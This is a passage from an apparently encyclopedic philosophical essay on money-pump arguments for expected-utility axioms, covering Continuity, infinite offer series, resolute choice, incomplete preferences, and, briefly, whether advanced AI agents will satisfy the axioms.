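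- Unrestricted domain: the agent has at least one acceptable choice at every decision node of every logically possible finite decision tree.
- Consistency: what is acceptable at a node is the same whether the agent reached it through a larger tree or started there.
- Consequentialism: only consequences matter, so if two trees make the same prospects available, acceptable choices lead to the same prospects in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

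Consistency requires Clara to choose on green as she would if there had been no wheel, so she takes the million. Consequentialism requires the tree with the wheel to lead to the same result as a single choice between a two-in-three chance of $1M and a one-in-three chance of $3M. So she must take the chance of $1M in the single choice, as Independence requires. Hammond shows that the three assumptions together imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Independence. If acceptable behavior also varies continuously with the probabilities, it must maximize expected utility.

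Clara's defenders can reply that her preferences give her a reason to reject one of the assumptions. A money pump is harder for them to answer, because in it she pays for something she could have kept for free.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, points out that such arguments often also assume, without saying so, the reduction of compound lotteries, which makes a two-stage gamble equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities. Clara could deny that a two-in-three chance of a one-in-two chance is the same to her as a one-in-three chance. She could then prefer the million whenever the wheel is involved and the chance of $3M when there is a single draw, without any conflict between her plans and her later choices.

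Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate this assumption in practice, but that dropping it makes decision trees awkward to evaluate. Dropping it would also mean leaving von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, in which only the overall probabilities count. If Clara cares about the number of stages, a defender of the axioms can include that number in the description of the outcomes.

### Continuity and the second candy bar

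Dan prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers one to sudden death, but he wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. His preferences therefore violate Continuity.

Suppose Dan holds a ticket that gives him two candy bars but carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. An exploiter offers to replace it with two bars without the risk for 10 cents. Dan prefers having two bars and 10 cents less to having one bar, and prefers one bar to the ticket, so by Transitivity he pays. He would still pay 10 cents if the chance of death were a million times smaller. In the reverse violation of Continuity, someone prefers any chance of the best outcome to a middling one for sure, and so would pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of gain.

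Dan gets a slightly lower chance of death for his money, so this is not quite a money pump. Gustafsson therefore needs a new principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a prospect that is arbitrarily likely to give the same outcome as turning it down. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps.

A better money pump can't close this gap completely. An agent might always prefer the prospect with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, and compare the chances of the next-worst outcome only to break ties. This agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but violates Continuity, and *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that no money pump can lead them to a sure loss.

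Dan might say that his life is infinitely more valuable to him than a candy bar, so the size of the risk doesn't matter. Gustafsson replies that Dan should then pay any finite amount, not just 10 cents, to remove an arbitrarily small risk, which seems fanatical. But he adds in a footnote that infinite differences in preference might justify such behavior, and that the argument is compelling where an agent has no rationally permitted infinite differences. This is a large concession, because infinite differences are the most natural reason for violating Continuity. Someone who finds Dan's attitude absurd already has a reason to accept the axiom, but the near-pump gives Dan little reason to change his mind.

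### Infinitely many offers

Some critics argue that money pumps prove too much, because an infinite series of offers can also exploit people who satisfy all the axioms. Suppose an exploiter offers Ann a dollar, then another, and so on without end. She can stop at any point by refusing an offer, and keep what she has. Each offer seems to make her richer, but if she never refuses, she must return all the money and pay one dollar more.

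Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. If it did, she could predict at the first offer that accepting would eventually cost her a dollar, while refusing would cost her nothing. She should then refuse, which contradicts the assumption that she must accept. He tentatively suggests that she should walk away at the start, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary. She would miss out on free money, but he treats only exploitation as a sign of irrationality.

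This proof depends on a refusal ending the series. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case where the offers continue after a refusal. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may eat whatever she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She cares most about staying, and after that about getting as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any one piece gives her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled, so she takes them all and is expelled. If she foresees that she will take all the later pieces, refusing the first won't prevent her expulsion, so Gustafsson's contradiction does not arise.

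The same paper describes a version with money, which it credits to Vann McGee. Someone will toss a coin until it lands tails. The first bet wins $3 if tails comes on the first toss, and loses $1 if it never comes. The second loses $4 if tails comes on the first toss and wins $9 if it comes on the second. The third loses $10 on the second toss and wins $21 on the third, and the pattern continues. Each bet has a positive expected value, which for the second is 9/4 − 4/2 = $0.25. But anyone who takes them all loses $1, since whenever one bet wins, the next loses a dollar more. The case assumes an agent whose utility rises in proportion to money without limit, which the four axioms allow.

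According to Arntzenius and colleagues, an agent who considers all the offers at once should choose a good combination, and need not accept each offer just because it is favorable on its own. If Eve decides piece by piece, can't bind herself to a plan, and is sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones, they think she is rationally required to take every piece. Her problem is that she can't bind herself, which they don't consider a failure of rationality.

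Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that a decision rule should not be excused just because it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. If that excuse worked in general, it would also cover Mr. S and Clara, who would both keep their money if they could bind themselves to refuse every offer. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) draws the opposite lesson from cases like Eve's, that money-pump arguments are invalid if appeals to binding and similar solutions fail.

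A more limited response is to apply money-pump arguments only to finite series of offers. There, an expected-utility maximizer who uses backward induction never pays for something they could have kept for free, so exploitation still distinguishes them from Mr. S and Clara, which it doesn't in an infinite series. The restriction barely weakens the case for the axioms, since Clara's pump uses two offers and Ann's uses four.

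## Can an agent escape by sticking to a plan?

Mr. S, Clara and Ann could all keep what they have by refusing every offer. They pay because of what they would or might do at a later offer. These predictions assume decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still open matter to a choice.

At the last offer in the Upfront pump, Mr. S holds job A and can swap it for C. Under separability, he chooses as he would if he had received no earlier offers, so he takes C. If his earlier plan to keep A could affect his choice, he might keep it. Refusing B would then lead to A, as would refusing to pay, so he would pay nothing. Similarly, Clara's pump works only if she takes the million once the wheel stops on green, and Ann's works only if it is rational for her to end up with the soured carpentry job. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists separability among the premises of its arguments for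 Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. Its argument for Continuity depends on separability indirectly, because it assumes the other three axioms.

### McClennen's resolute agent

Edward McClennen rejected separability in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and defended resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent considers all the outcomes that any plan could reach, picks a plan that leads to one worth choosing, and carries it out. Mr. S can reach A, A−, B or C. He would not aim for A−, since A is the same job without the payment. If he plans to refuse all three offers and does so, he keeps A and loses no money. McClennen argued that resolute choice is better because agents who reason backward can be exploited.

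Mr. S needs a job to aim for, but whichever one he considers, he prefers another. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still judge some option worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if not. In a vicious cycle no plan is justified, so resoluteness doesn't help. McClennen assumed that there is always something worth choosing, but Davidson and his colleagues denied this about Mr. S in 1955. Clara doesn't have this problem, because before the spin she prefers the plan that gives her a one-in-three chance of $3M.

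Suppose Mr. S does settle on A. At the last offer, his plan requires him to keep A, but he prefers C. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of what a resolute agent does then, three of which it finds in McClennen's writings, and rejects all six.

### Acting against a present preference

On the simplest account, Mr. S keeps A even though he prefers C. Gustafsson attributes this version to David Gauthier and to Lara Buchak, whose *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends preferences like Clara's. In Buchak's theory, an agent may give a chance of doing better less weight than its probability. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $1M has utility 1 and $3M has utility 3, and Clara gives chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45. A sure $1M is worth 1 to her and a 1/2 chance of $3M is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so she prefers the sure $1M. But a 2/3 chance of $1M is worth 0.45 × 1 = 0.45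 and a 1/3 chance of $3M is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so she prefers the chance of $3M.

If Clara can stick to a plan even when she would prefer to abandon it, she can refuse to pay the $100 and, if the wheel stops on green, refuse the million as well. Gustafsson objects that refusing the million would be irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything she cares about, and she prefers the million all things considered. Gauthier answers that following the plan leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it, since without the plan she would have paid $100. Gustafsson, citing Michael Bratman, replies that this comparison is no longer relevant once the wheel has stopped, because her alternative is then a million dollars.

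He seems right about her situation on green. But his objection depends on judging her choices one at a time, so it won't persuade someone who thinks rationality applies to whole plans. That person has to accept, though, that Clara can rationally turn down what she most wants when she knows all the relevant facts and has no further choices to make.

### Changing preferences or removing options

McClennen's 1990 account avoids this result because it holds that adopting a plan changes how the agent evaluates later options. By the last offer, Mr. S prefers A to C and has no temptation to resist. Gustafsson answers that if Mr. S must acquire other preferences to escape, something was wrong with the original ones, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) found that people do not let anyone pump them continuously. Gustafsson replies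 similarly that people who revise their preferences to avoid this have learned the lesson of the money-pump argument.

On another account, which Gustafsson traces to Robert Strotz and an early paper by Hammond, an agent who adopts a plan can no longer deviate from it. This is hard to believe of ordinary plans. Odysseus could not steer toward the Sirens because his crew had tied him to the mast, and being tied up was an extra option, separate from simply sailing past. Mr. S's decision tree contains no such option. Gustafsson raises the same objection to changing one's preferences, which he also counts as an extra option.

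Rabinowicz thinks this complaint fails against resolute choice in general, because a resolute agent still faces a new decision at every offer and could deviate each time. His planning therefore does not change the decision problem. Gustafsson also replies by adding the extra option to the tree and attaching a high cost to it. If binding himself or revising his preferences cost Mr. S $1,000, he would rather pay the exploiter $25. The cost makes sense for physical restraints. It is less clear how anyone could charge Mr. S for making up his mind, although one possible case is enough for a money-pump argument.

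### Caring about risks and plans

A resolute agent might also care about keeping to plans. In 1997 McClennen proposed a second-order preference for steadfastness, meaning a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson answers that this would be part of the agent's overall preferences, which the axioms already cover. The better version treats keeping or breaking the plan as part of the outcome. Mr. S can prefer C to A and still prefer "A, as planned" to "C, breaking the plan", so he keeps A without acting against any preference.

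In 1989 the economist Mark Machina defended a similar view about risk, holding that risks an agent has already borne can matter to what the agent prefers now. In his example, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but prefers tossing a coin to either. Expected utility theory seems to forbid this, since the average of two equal utilities can't be higher than both. The coin lands heads, for Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat. If she applied her original ranking to only the options still open, she would want another toss. If the wheel lands on green, Clara could likewise say that she has already run a one-in-three risk of getting nothing, and that the million is no longer the safe choice it would have been without the wheel.

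Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat by a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her, and once the outcomes are described this way, the mother can ignore the rest of the tree. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Rationality doesn't require indifference to fairness. He thinks it does require indifference to merely having adopted a plan, because at the last offer Mr. S's reasons for planning to keep A no longer apply, and Mr. S preferred C to A even when he made the plan.

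Gustafsson gives a similar answer to an agent who hates being pumped. In the classic pump, Mr. S might refuse to trade B for A− because he could once have had A for free. Gustafsson's answer is that A is gone by then, so its loss is a sunk cost. This answer is weaker in the Upfront pump, because Mr. S still holds A when the exploiter asks for $25. Gustafsson says that Mr. S can foresee that he won't keep A and should regard it as a cost that will be sunk. But the objection to paying is that he could have kept A for free. If that objection is fair, Mr. S's dislike of being pumped gives him an intelligible reason to refuse. He would then take B at the next offer, and the exploiter would get nothing.

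These replies restrict what a rational person may care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that they therefore depart from a purely formal decision theory. John Broome argues that some restriction is unavoidable, because without one the requirements of rationality would rule out little or nothing. But a defender of the axioms could accept Broome's point and still allow that a rational person may value steadfastness for its own sake, as many people seem to.

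### Self-control over time

Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent with a benign cycle escapes the pump, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He sees resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have in different degrees and can train. What it is rational for someone to do now depends on their present beliefs and values, including whether they expect to follow through. He recommends what he calls wise choice, in which the agent considers only plans they expect to carry out if they adopt them. If Mr. S trusts himself, he can refuse every offer, but if he knows he will give in, he should reason backward and will end up paying.

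Rabinowicz compares such a person to a couple who share their property but make decisions separately. If they own a boat, the wife might prefer a cottage to the boat and the boat to a caravan, while the husband prefers the caravan to the cottage. She pays a small fee to swap the boat for a cottage, he pays one to swap the cottage for a caravan, and she pays another to swap the caravan for the boat. They have lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences and each trade was reasonable for the person who made it. They would do better if they coordinated, but failing to do so doesn't make either of them irrational.

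The comparison fits Clara better than Mr. S, since her earlier and later selves disagree about the million, much as the couple do. Mr. S prefers C to A throughout. His trouble comes from preferences he holds at the same time, and a lack of self-control does not explain them.

### Ann and the jobs she turned down

Resoluteness is much less demanding when preferences are incomplete. On the last of Gustafsson's six accounts, which he finds in a 1995 paper by Rabinowicz, an agent follows a plan as long as they don't prefer to deviate. This doesn't help Mr. S, who prefers to deviate at the last offer. But Ann can't rank nursing against carpentry, so she can plan to keep her nursing job and stick to that plan without acting against a preference.

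In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule of this kind, which forbids choosing an option if you strictly prefer one you have already turned down. In the two-step pump, if Ann swaps nursing (A) for carpentry (B), she has turned down A. She prefers A to A−, nursing with a pay cut, so the rule forbids A− and she stays a carpenter. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so she isn't passing up an option she prefers.

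The rule also protects her in the four-offer Precaution pump. Once she has refused A−, she can't accept the version with a $200 cut. If she then refuses carpentry, she can't accept carpentry with a pay cut, so she keeps A. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B at full pay, and she has no reason to take A− as a precaution.

Thornley argues that the rule never forces such an agent to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers, and she reasons backward. Suppose she turned down X and now faces Y and Z, where she prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The rule excludes Y, which she prefers to Z. But by transitivity she prefers X to both, so she would have foreseen this choice and taken X. Mr. S's preferences are not transitive, and the rule does force him to act against one of them. Once he has refused B, which he prefers to C, he must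 also refuse C and keep A, although he prefers C to A.

Gustafsson replied to Thornley that this was the same conservative form of resolute choice he had already criticized. He argues that when Ann holds B and can have A−, she has no reason to exclude A−, because she does not prefer B to it and A is no longer available. He adds that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, since Ann could also avoid them by having complete preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes a similar point about the Precaution pump. If Ann refuses B and then faces A and B−, her only reason for not planning on B− was presumably that B was better, and B is no longer available.

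This shows that Ann is permitted to deviate from her plan, but not that she must. Her preferences also permit her to stay a carpenter when she could take A−. Gustafsson needs the claim that her first swap was already irrational, even if she was sure she would stop there. His derivation of that claim depends on separability. Anyone who rejects separability has to explain why a job Ann can no longer have should matter to her, while anyone who accepts it, along with the rest of his derivation, has to call her irrational for moving from nursing to carpentry at full pay and staying there. The second consequence is harder to accept, since she doesn't prefer the job she gave up to the one she has now.

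### Does the rule fill the gaps?

A commenter on Thornley's post objected that the rule gradually makes Ann's preferences complete. Once she has given up A for B, she acts as if she preferred B to A−. If she had to complete her preferences to avoid the money pump, Gustafsson's point about changing preferences would apply, and the pump would have shown that her incomplete preferences were irrational. Thornley concedes that an agent's options narrow in this way, but says that her preferences would become fully complete only if she turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

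He also describes behavior that would still reveal a gap. Suppose Ann chooses nursing over carpentry, later swaps nursing for carpentry, and then refuses an extra $100 to return to nursing. The first two choices suggest that she prefers neither job. If she were indifferent, she would have taken the $100 and returned. The rule permits all three choices.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences commit an agent to a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy would. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answers with a formal rule for choosing plans. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. For Ann, this rules out swapping twice, because keeping A dominates it. Petersen proves that an agent who combines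 this rule with backward induction avoids both pumps that force a loss and pumps that merely permit one, even under uncertainty. The proof assumes only that the agent never strictly prefers the last option in a chain to the first when it likes each option at least as much as the next. It doesn't need Completeness or full Transitivity.

Petersen also addresses completion, which he calls trammelling. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but the mule still has no preference for hay. For agents who don't know what choices lie ahead, he proves that completion occurs only if new options appear, and that its extent is then limited by the number of mutually incomparable options.

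A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answered that this just moves all the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. That fairly describes behavior within a single decision tree, where an agent following one plan can look like it has a complete ranking, but it doesn't follow that the agent has one. Ann could pick carpentry at the outset, but if the only alternative had been nursing at slightly lower pay, she would still have been free to pick nursing.

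### Predictions about artificial agents

Writers on AI safety often use money-pump arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. Thornley separates this prediction from the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy them. He says that even if separability is a correct norm, an artificial agent's choices might still depend on options it has turned down, and that such an agent could remember those options better than humans can. Gustafsson replies that his objection was never about memory, and that he sees no reason why judging choices only by their consequences should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. Adam Bales argues in "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" (2023) that even if we can expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as if maximizing expected utility. An agent's design may matter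 more than the threat of exploitation. Wang (2025) notes in "Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?" that developers typically build machine-learning agents to balance several objectives. An agent that adds up its objectives with fixed weights can rank every pair of options, whether or not anyone tries to pump it.
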